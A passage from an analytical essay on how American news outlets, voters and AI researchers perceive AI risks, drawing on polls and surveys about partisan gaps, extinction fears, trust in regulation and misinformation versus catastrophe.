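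Right-leaning outlets also disagree with one another about catastrophe. When Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI might be the most dangerous technology humanity had ever created, Fox interviewed him. The Daily Wire, a conservative website, complained that he had no senior position or impressive technical background and had evidently joined Anthropic already planning to quit. It listed outlets with quite different politics that had run similar stories, including the Wall Street Journal, TIME and NBC News.

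### A thin sample of the right

The outlets furthest to the right supplied only 5.8 percent of the American articles, or about 460. Those furthest to the left supplied about twice as many, and outlets just left of centre supplied more than half of the sample. With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about five points between right and left. The seven-point gap on misuse is only a little larger than that, while the eleven-point gaps on discrimination and socioeconomic harm are less likely to be due to chance.

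The choice of outlets is a bigger problem. According to the extended version of the paper by Allaham and colleagues, three websites, Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, published 354 of the right-leaning articles, or about three-quarters. NewsBusters alone published a quarter. It belongs to the Media Research Center, an organisation that exists to document liberal bias in the media, so its writers would be expected to report on liberal bias in chatbots. Without NewsBusters, the right's lead on discrimination might shrink considerably.

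The center was still making the same argument more than a year after the sample ended. In December 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), the center's campaign against what it regards as online censorship, publicised an appearance by its vice president Dan Schneider on *Fox & Friends*. Schneider rejected predictions of mass layoffs from what the group called "left-wing doomsayers", and warned that AI systems were already "excellent at censoring conservatives". This emphasis on bias over jobs is close to the pattern in the table.

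Forbes and Fortune supplied roughly four-fifths of the articles in the group just right of centre. This probably helps to explain why the group reported socioeconomic harm more than any other, at 40.2 percent, since business magazines write about jobs and markets whatever their politics. Treating this group and the one further right together as "the right" would mix the business press with political blogs.

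The sample has few or no articles from several important outlets. Neither the Wall Street Journal nor Fox News is among the five largest contributors to any group, although Fox Business is. Paywalls skewed the sample toward articles people can read for free, although the New York Times still contributed 366 articles.

*Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) examines Fox News's discussion of AI risk since the release of ChatGPT. Hansen found that Fox mainly traced the risk to China and to a left it saw as pushing its ideology too far, and treated protection against it as each individual's responsibility. Hansen calls this a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism. The study interprets the language of only one network, so it can't establish how far Fox differs from its rivals, and Hansen openly favours a different way of talking about AI. But it identifies a worry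 about China that the table doesn't show separately, because the MIT list puts the race between countries to develop AI under socioeconomic harm, with layoffs and data-centre emissions.

Outlets may also be covering AI the way they cover everything else. A website that accuses chatbots of leftist bias, for example, may say the same about universities and films, in which case its stories show little about its view of AI in particular. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, tested this idea by region, comparing about 8,900 articles on AI with 4,000 on other subjects from 12 news organisations. North American articles on AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson than those from China, India and the Middle East. The gap fell to 5 points once the researchers adjusted for how negative the articles were overall. North American news was more negative about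 other subjects than about AI. Piper and Pearman did not compare left-leaning with right-leaning outlets, and Allaham and colleagues had no articles on other subjects for comparison.

Both samples end in the autumn of 2024, before Donald Trump began his second term and gave allies from the technology industry influential roles in government. So they can't show how right-leaning outlets responded when their own side took charge of AI policy.

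### Older studies and a reversal

Earlier research gave more support to the familiar left-right division. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets emphasised ethics and discrimination. But most articles on both sides started from an industry concern, such as a new product.

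Five years later, the British division was hard to find. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 by theme. The most common theme, "impending danger", accounted for 37 percent of all the headlines. Its share was 47 percent in the Times, 34 percent in the Telegraph and 29 percent in the Daily Mail, which their readers consider right-wing, and 32 percent in the left-wing Guardian. The right-wing papers therefore differed more from each other than the typical one did from the Guardian. But the theme covered both a warning that AI put a quarter of jobs at risk and Elon Musk's talk of "annihilation", so two papers with similar shares could have been writing about quite different fears. Roe and Perkins also acknowledged that they might have missed a political division because their study was short.

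*Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, 2023) measured the emotional tone of 7,840 articles and found that liberal-leaning US outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones. Based on a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed the difference to liberal outlets' greater concern that AI would magnify social biases. The tone of coverage also became more negative after the death of George Floyd in May 2020, when racial injustice dominated the news. That timing fits their explanation, though the pandemic was also making the news more negative in those months.

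This looks like the opposite of what Allaham and colleagues found about discrimination, but the two teams studied different outlets at different times. According to Virginia Tech News' *How certain media talk about AI may have everything to do with political ideology* (2023), Yi and her co-authors collected articles published from May 2019 to May 2021, and their conservative outlets included the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, which have little in common with Hot Air or NewsBusters. Before ChatGPT, stories about biased AI usually concerned facial recognition or hiring software, and the victims were likely to be women or people of colour. Once millions of people could ask a chatbot about Trump or have it draw the founding fathers, conservatives had their own complaint about bias.

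## Do voters' worries about AI follow party lines?

American voters' worries about AI did not follow party lines in 2023, but they had begun to by 2026. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives told the polling company YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

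So the fear that commentators often assign to no party is now more common on the left, though many people on the right share it. In another poll that month, 60 percent of Donald Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The size of the partisan gap depends on whether pollsters ask how worried people are, whom they trust to regulate AI, or what they would give up to make it safer.

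### How the gap opened

YouGov asks how concerned people are, "if at all", that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and counts those who answer "very" or "somewhat" as concerned. Asking this might create the fear it is meant to measure, so in 2023 YouGov tried a second version. It added "impossible" as an answer and no longer came after a question about pausing AI that mentioned profound risks. The results hardly changed. In the second version, 46 percent were concerned and 10 percent chose "impossible".

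The national figure changed little over the next two and a half years. It was 43 percent in November 2023 (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023), 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent again that June (YouGov, 2025), and 45 percent in a poll that ended on 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026). In the 2026 poll, it was 52 percent among Democrats, 48 percent among Republicans and 38 percent among independents. Independents may not have been less worried, since 22 percent of them answered "not sure", compared with 12 percent of Democrats. The sample included between 300 and 370 people from each party, so chance alone could produce a gap of about ten points, and the four-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is weak evidence of a division.

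The 17-point gap in September arose partly because YouGov compared liberals with conservatives. That leaves out the many Democrats who call themselves moderates, whom a comparison of parties would include. But the two parties' voters also differed. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on a poll of 2,064 adults for the news outlet Politico, taken in mid-September. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, 70 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, ten points more than among Trump's voters.

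Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has a milder question. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. On this question Republicans used to be the more worried party. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025. Among Republicans it fell nine points after 2023, to 50 percent. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party with that party.)

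Pew finds the two parties equally worried about AI, while YouGov finds the left more worried. These results are compatible because the left became more worried relative to the right in both series, but Republicans were well ahead when Pew's began and the two sides were almost level when YouGov's began. The change isn't visible in Pew's national total, which was 52 percent in both 2023 and June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

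The left seems to have become more worried about AI than the right mostly in 2026. In October 2025 Travis M. surveyed Americans about 16 AI worries for the website Clearer Thinking and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on how concerned people were overall, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Early in 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. By late September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The surveys asked different questions, so the timing of the change is only approximate.

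### Worried and very worried

The 24-point gap on "very serious" risks is much wider than the gap on whether there is any risk. YouGov's April poll showed the same pattern for particular harms. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to be concerned, but Democrats were more often *very* concerned.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned: Democrats | Very concerned: Republicans | Very or somewhat: Democrats | Very or somewhat: Republicans |
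|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentrated in technology companies | 54% | 34% | 72% | 68% |
| Replacement of jobs | 59% | 42% | 81% | 79% |
| Political propaganda | 63% | 46% | 78% | 71% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 41% | 32% | 71% | 62% |
| Misleading deepfakes | 68% | 60% | 83% | 83% |
| End of the human race | 21% | 18% | 52% | 48% |

YouGov put each item except the last to about two-thirds of its sample, so gaps of less than about twelve points on those items could be due to chance. The gaps in strong concern about company power, jobs and propaganda are larger.

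Polling gives only limited support to the usual division of AI worries between left and right. Propaganda alarmed more Democrats than Republicans, but deepfakes worried nearly everyone. Extinction was among the least partisan fears in the poll that spring.

The item on bias used the phrase "societal biases", which fits the left's meaning of algorithmic bias better than the right's. When YouGov asked in the same poll whether people trusted AI to make unbiased decisions, 54 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans had little or no trust, though the two parties may well have been thinking of different victims of bias.

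*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a June and July 2026 survey about the effects people expected AI to have over ten years. Democrats were again somewhat more pessimistic than Republicans on every subject. Among Democrats, 57 percent expected AI to make online news less accurate, compared with 45 percent of Republicans. The figures were 66 and 57 percent for children's safety, and 66 and 50 percent for jobs. The gap was widest on the environment, at 58 and 37 percent, which is unsurprising given how the parties differ on the environment generally. But only 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI's effect on the country as a whole to be negative.

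### Whom people trust to regulate it

Trust in the government to regulate AI has changed more than worry about AI. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, a year into Trump's second term, the share had fallen to 61 percent among Republicans and risen to 74 percent among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The later survey had 5,119 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

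Pew also asked whether people were confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In 2024, nearly equal shares of Republicans (60 percent) and Democrats (59 percent) lacked confidence. Two years later, that share had fallen to 53 percent among Republicans and risen to 65 percent among Democrats.

On the four measures below, the left has become more worried or distrustful relative to the right. Each cell shows the party or ideology with more worry or distrust.

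| Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap | Total swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Republicans by 16 (2024) | Democrats by 13 (2026) | 29 points |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | Conservatives by 3 (2023) | Liberals by 17 (2026) | 20 points |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Republicans by 13 (2023) | Democrats by 1 (2025) | 14 points |
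| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | Republicans by 1 (2024) | Democrats by 12 (2026) | 13 points |

People's trust in AI regulation also depends on which government a pollster names. Anderson and Bishop reported that in March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China.

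The partisan gap is much wider when a question names the party leaders. In February and March 2026, Annenberg asked people whether Harris would have done a better job than Trump on several issues. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports a gap between the parties of 76 points on inflation, 75 on immigration and 65 on regulating AI. AI had the smallest gap of the issues tested, and 24 percent of people thought the two would have done about the same job on it, compared with 7 percent on immigration. Even so, most voters already had a partisan view of who would handle AI better, though neither candidate was known mainly for a position on it.

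### What people would give up

Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI, and the Democratic majority is larger. In the summer of 2026, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 77 and 53 percent in the spring. The gap between the parties narrowed only from 24 points to 22, so ScienceBlog's description of it as shrinking "to almost nothing" is an exaggeration. In the summer survey, 31 percent of Republicans thought the government had got it about right, compared with 12 percent of Democrats.

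Democrats have the least confidence in the government to regulate AI, yet they are also the most eager for it to do so. These views are compatible, because someone can want strict rules and doubt that this administration will write good ones. Answers to a poll question about regulation in general don't show whether a person wants a new law or a new president.

Respondents can also say they want more regulation without giving anything up. Questions that mention a trade-off are more informative, and a modest drawback puts off very few people. In a national poll released on 30 September, 86 percent of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only 9 percent were opposed, so most Republicans must have been in favour. Given four options on the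 pace of AI, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

In the Politico poll, 48 percent of people thought AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted companies to continue because of the benefits. Among Harris voters, 58 percent favoured a pause, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters. This 14-point gap is a little wider than the 10-point gap on whether AI might destroy humanity.

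The likely reason is competition with China. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quoted Politico's finding that Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep America's lead over other countries. The public was split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, although 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A Trump voter can believe in the danger and still oppose a pause if they think a Chinese system would be at least as dangerous and much harder to control. Such a voter disagrees with a Harris voter about which risk is worse, but may be just as frightened.

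Of the three kinds of question, those about trust divide the parties most, but the gap is wide only when they mention politicians. Democrats and Republicans differed by 13 points on confidence in the government and by 18 on trust in the United States as a regulator, about the same as their gap on a pause. They differ least on whether they worry at all, but they differ more on how intensely they worry than on either of those trust questions.

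### Why the left became more worried

Events must explain part of the rise in fear. After public warnings about rogue AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), a Quinnipiac poll found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Pew found that the share of people who had heard "a lot" about AI also rose, from 26 percent in December 2022 to 48 percent in February 2026. But conservatives lived through the same events and were no more worried about extinction in September 2026 than in 2023, so something else must account for the political difference.

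One possible explanation is which party holds power. Voters tend to trust the government more when their own side runs it, which would predict the reversal in Pew's figures on regulation, where Republicans' confidence rose and Democrats' fell. A Democrat who distrusts the administration may also see AI itself as more dangerous, because she distrusts the people in charge of containing it. But the change of president can't explain most of the rise in Democrats' general worry about AI. On Pew's question about daily life, their concern rose 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president, and only another 5 points by June 2025.

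A second possibility is that voters take cues from politicians. The best evidence for this comes from experiments on issues other than AI. In a 2003 paper, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported showing students either a generous or a harsh welfare policy and telling some of them which party supported it. Liberals backed even the harsh policy when told Democrats supported it, and conservatives backed even the generous one when told Republicans did. The students generally denied that the party label had influenced them.

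Politicians can probably sway voters' views on AI because so few people have strong commitments on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A person who seldom thinks about a danger has less reason to resist a trusted politician's view of it. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, drew a similar lesson from the Annenberg survey, saying that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

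Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, but 60 percent of his voters see at least a moderate risk of destruction, so they have not simply followed his cue. The cue may still have kept conservatives from growing more worried while events made everyone else more afraid. It may also have made liberals more worried, since people sometimes take a position because an opponent rejects it. That would explain why the liberal figure moved and the conservative one did not. The polls on AI can't confirm this, because the pollsters didn't tell a random subset of respondents where Trump stood.

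Voters have also heard conflicting cues. AllSides described an "improbable alliance" against the "AI oligarchs" in 2026, whose prominent members included Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican Ron DeSantis, while both parties otherwise proceeded cautiously. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for slower development of advanced AI. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

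Opposition to data centres is the strongest evidence that voters do not simply follow their party's leader on AI. Trump has made AI development an economic priority, but the share of Republicans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 39 to 54 percent between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys. Among Democrats it rose from 57 to 69 percent. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, so a change in respondents does not explain the rise. Voters may need less guidance from politicians on data centres because these can directly affect their electricity bills and the view from their homes.

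A third explanation is that voters now associate the AI companies with the administration. In the annual Axios Harris Poll ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. In the ranking published in May 2026 it was 12 points higher, and the partisan gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X had widened too. Republicans were also more likely to say their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, by 44 percent to 35. John Gerzema, the chief executive of the Harris Poll, said that apart from Anthropic the AI firms had "all shifted to the right".

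Anthropic was an exception, with a partisan gap of only one point, although it faced the same president and the same news about AI. It had infuriated the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Its overall reputation was also much better than OpenAI's. If Democrats distrusted AI companies only because a Republican was in office, they should have rated Anthropic poorly too. But this is only one company, and its products or publicity may have made the difference. Opinions of companies are also not the same as opinions of danger, although the widest gap in strong concern in YouGov's table was over the power of technology companies, which fits this explanation.

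Age probably also explains some of the change. Pew found that between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42 to 55 percent, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 percent. Younger voters lean left, so a worry that spreads among them will raise the Democratic figure even if party has no influence on anyone's views. Axios made this point about jobs, since young people fear that AI will take the entry-level work they are looking for. But people over 65 were still the most concerned age group in 2026, at 59 percent, so the age pattern does not fully match the party pattern.

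Experience with AI seems to explain less. YouGov (2026) found in March that 28 percent of very conservative people used AI regularly, compared with 18 percent of very liberal people. People who use AI often are less gloomy about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54 percent of those who had not used it in the past month. But Democrats and Republicans differed very little in how much they used AI, and about a third of each party were heavy users.

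The next change of president will help distinguish between these explanations. If the main cause is which party holds power, Democrats' confidence in regulators should recover under a Democrat, and Republicans should again become the more suspicious party. If the gap comes from young people's fears about work, it should remain after the change.

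## Do people fear misinformation more than catastrophe?

On most poll questions, more Americans worry about misinformation than about extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, for example, far more people in both parties worried about misleading deepfakes than about the end of the human race. But when researchers ask separately how likely each danger is and how much damage it would do, people rate extinction as less likely but more damaging than most other harms. People can therefore cite surveys to show either that the public cares about present harms or that it fears catastrophe, depending on which kind of question they choose.

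### Surveys that asked about both

Misinformation was the top worry in Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study published by Clearer Thinking. In the study, 403 Americans saw 16 worries one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Scams and authoritarian control came next, and these top three scored well above almost everything else. The list had no item on extinction, and the nearest, superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people in every field), came 13th. About half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each worry, and the definition of superintelligence mentioned possible harm to humanity but not death. The others also read a longer description, which warned of "the end of all life on earth".

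The worries below the top three had similar scores, so the one in thirteenth place was not far behind the one in fourth. On average, participants were at least "somewhat concerned" about all of them except the suffering of AI systems themselves, which came last.

The study offers little support for the idea that misinformation is a left-wing worry. Travis M. reported no political link for misinformation or superintelligence, only weak ones for inequality and discrimination. People who considered themselves spiritual were somewhat more worried about superintelligence, so spirituality predicted that fear better than politics did. But Travis M. left out correlations below 0.15, so a slight political difference over misinformation could have gone unreported. The participants also answered in October 2025, before most of the party differences emerged.

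Politics was also the top concern in a larger poll by Reuters and the polling company Ipsos in August 2025. According to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 77 percent of 4,446 adults worried that someone could use AI to stir up political chaos. Fewer were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently (71 percent) or thought it would have unpredictable consequences that people could not ultimately control (67 percent). Lange and Alper, who covered the poll for Reuters, connected the worry about political chaos with the spread of realistic fake videos. The month before, Donald Trump had posted a fake video of Barack Obama being arrested.

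The 77 percent figure probably overstates the fear of misinformation. According to Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*, the item referred to "political chaos caused by U.S. rivals". Someone who distrusts China or Russia could agree with that without thinking much about false content. The 67 percent figure doesn't measure fear of extinction either, because a stock market crash would also be an unpredictable consequence that people could not control.

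The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 seems to suggest the opposite, because 73 percent of respondents were concerned about human survival, and about half of those were very concerned. When the pollsters asked them to choose between two dangers, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so.

These answers show that more Americans fear misuse of AI than loss of control over it, but they don't show that more fear present harms than catastrophe. Both options described harm to humanity, and either could lead to catastrophe. Misuse, for example, includes a terrorist building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. The answers also don't show how many people had deepfakes in mind.

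Quinnipiac's 73 percent is also much higher than YouGov's figures for the end of the human race, probably in large part because of wording. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cites a December 2025 YouGov survey in which 77 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. In April 2026, only 45 percent told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Concern is very unlikely to have fallen that much in four months. A threat to humanity can fall far short of extinction, and people agree more readily that something *could* happen than that it *will*. About as many people were concerned about a threat to humanity as were worried about political chaos in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, but far fewer were concerned about extinction than about deepfakes.

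### How likely, how bad

A person who is concerned about a danger may think it likely, or terrible, or both. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) measured these judgments separately in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. In October 2023, they asked about 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 things that advanced AI might cause within a decade or two. Participants used sliders to rate how likely each one was, from 0 to 100 percent, and how much it would affect society, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

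Voters and experts both rated the existential scenarios (extinction, the collapse of civilisation and an oppressive government run by AI) as much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging. They rated accidents in the middle on both scales. The researchers' accident category included a society that can no longer tell what information is true because people rely too heavily on AI that makes things up. Voters rated both likelihood and damage higher than experts did, especially for terrorist attacks.

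Some invented figures illustrate how the same people can put either fear first. Suppose that 100 voters rate three dangers and that their average answers are these:

| Danger (illustrative figures) | Likelihood within 20 years | Damage if it happens, from 0 to 100 | Likelihood × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation that swings an election | 80% | 40 | 32 |
| Mass unemployment | 50% | 60 | 30 |
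| Human extinction | 5% | 100 | 5 |

These voters rated misinformation as the most likely harm and extinction as the most damaging. Multiplying likelihood by damage gives a rough measure of expected harm, and misinformation ranks first on that too. But this result depends on a damage scale that stops at 100, which makes extinction only two and a half times as bad as a swung election. If a voter thinks extinction is 1,000 times as bad, and the election counts as 1, the expected harm is 0.8 for misinformation (80 percent of 1) and 50 for extinction (5 percent of 1,000). Much of the disagreement between the AI ethics and AI safety camps is about how likely extinction is and how much worse it would be than a swung election.

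If pollsters asked these voters about each danger separately, many would probably say they worry about all three, because a 5 percent chance of extinction is enough to frighten most people. If each voter could name only one danger, very few might name extinction.

People's estimates of small probabilities are also unreliable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events. When a poll asks ordinary voters for the chance of extinction, their answers may therefore depend more on how the question is asked than on what they believe.

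### What would make people act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which worries would motivate people to act. They surveyed 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the best and the worst at motivating an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

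This method prevents people from calling every message important, as many do when they rate messages one by one. A message could score well only if people placed it above others, and each person saw each message about three times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, which suggests the subject mattered more than the wording. Messages about weapons came third, with modest results. People tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

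The ranking looks quite different if we count how many people worry about each risk. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In the foundation's own survey of five countries in June 2025, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. These shares are nearly equal, and jobs come far ahead of extinction only when people have to choose among the risks. Jain's survey of registered voters showed a similar gap between the share who thought extinction likely and the share who treated AI as a top issue.

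The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and to the oldest respondents. Weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic risk, so conservatives do respond to at least some warnings of catastrophe. They may respond more to an attack by an identifiable enemy than to a machine that escapes control. Women responded more than men to messages about children, and people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality.

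Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction failed as a theme. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from work on other subjects and did not test them on AI. The last explanation fits the web search data best. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low apart from a peak around the extinction statement of May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, after news of Adam Raine's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them.

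Later reporting also supports the view that children are a prominent concern. Axios spoke to governors of both parties in February 2026, and most said voters feared AI's effect on children and jobs and found the technology creepy. Axios judged children to be the most potent of these issues. It cited polling by Fabrizio Ward in which 90 percent of women over 50 were concerned about the lack of national standards to protect children from AI.

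One reason for caution about the message test is that Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public. They believe that AI could cause human extinction, and they hope that pressure over jobs and children will produce laws, such as compulsory safety tests, that also reduce the risk of extinction. They therefore had a practical interest in finding a message that works, though no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail. A more serious limitation is that misinformation was not one of the six themes, so the test can't show whether it would have done better than the extinction message, or whether people who tell pollsters they are worried about deepfakes would do anything about them.

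Choosing the most motivating message is also much easier than contacting a representative. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. So the winning theme may produce less political action than one would expect from its score. The test took place before the 2026 warnings about rogue AI agents and before the rise in liberals' fear of extinction, so existential risk might do better today.

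### What experts put first

Experts' rankings of AI risks depend on the question as much as voters' do. In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About half of them were asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86 percent saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Seventy-three percent said the same about AI that helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses.

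Grace and colleagues asked researchers to estimate the probability of extinction. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other researchers in the survey were asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second estimate should be no higher than the first. The researchers evidently had no settled number in mind. The 5 percent chance of extinction also can't be compared with the 86 percent concern about false information, because the two figures measure different things.

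Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers objected to the survey's framing and to its funding links with effective altruism. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) similarly argued that asking researchers for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their views are. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand. Malicious use came up in 11 percent of the answers, misinformation in 9 percent, jobs in 7 percent and existential risk in 3 percent.

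O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 percent figure as a corrective to the AI safety camp. But most people consider an existential catastrophe unlikely, so they may not name it when asked for a single worry. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction could easily name misinformation instead, because it is already here, so this result doesn't contradict the 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about controlling AI, superintelligent systems and the loss of human agency separately from existential risk. Adding these, which together came to another 7 percent, would make the broader category about as large as misinformation, although some answers may have counted in more than one category.

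They also gave the researchers a list of possible harms from an earlier survey of the British public. Both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about AI's benefits. More than a third of the public did not believe AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the researchers.

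A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), shows how close the two fears can be when experts judge them on the same scale. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 participants estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. The risks came from the MIT list that Allaham and colleagues had used for news articles.

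False information came fifth, with an average score of 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5. The top score was 3.49, so the leading risks were practically tied. But the experts gave false information a 12.8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to deceive people or design weapons. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack that killed nobody could meet that standard, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of mass death, let alone extinction.

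The order changed again when the experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent. Deliberate disinformation was third, at 22.1 percent, with dangerous capabilities close behind at 21.6 percent. The order may have changed partly because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose their top three from the whole list. The list also separated worries about information into three options (false information, disinformation and the loss of a shared reality), which may have divided the votes of experts who feared for public debate.

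The period that experts consider makes an even larger difference. For its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting of political and business leaders at Davos, surveyed more than 1,300 people, few of them AI specialists, about 33 global risks. They ranked misinformation and disinformation second for severity over the next two years, and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th. Over ten years, the two ranked fourth and fifth, and the AI category rose further than any other risk. The Forum attributes its low two-year ranking to respondents seeing AI's own dangers as still distant, or counting them under other headings, such as war or misinformation. The categories only roughly match the fears of misinformation and catastrophe, because people can spread false content without AI, and adverse outcomes could include job losses as well as extinction.

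The same survey also asked respondents to pick the single top risk for 2026. Misinformation came fifth and adverse outcomes of AI came eighth, with 4 percent of the votes. When each respondent has one vote and 33 risks to choose from, a small group of very worried people can lift a risk into the top ten, whereas an average severity score also counts everyone who thinks the danger is remote. This probably explains why AI ranked so much lower for 2028, since respondents can't have expected it to be a leading danger in 2026, a trivial one by 2028 and a leading one again by 2036.

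## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

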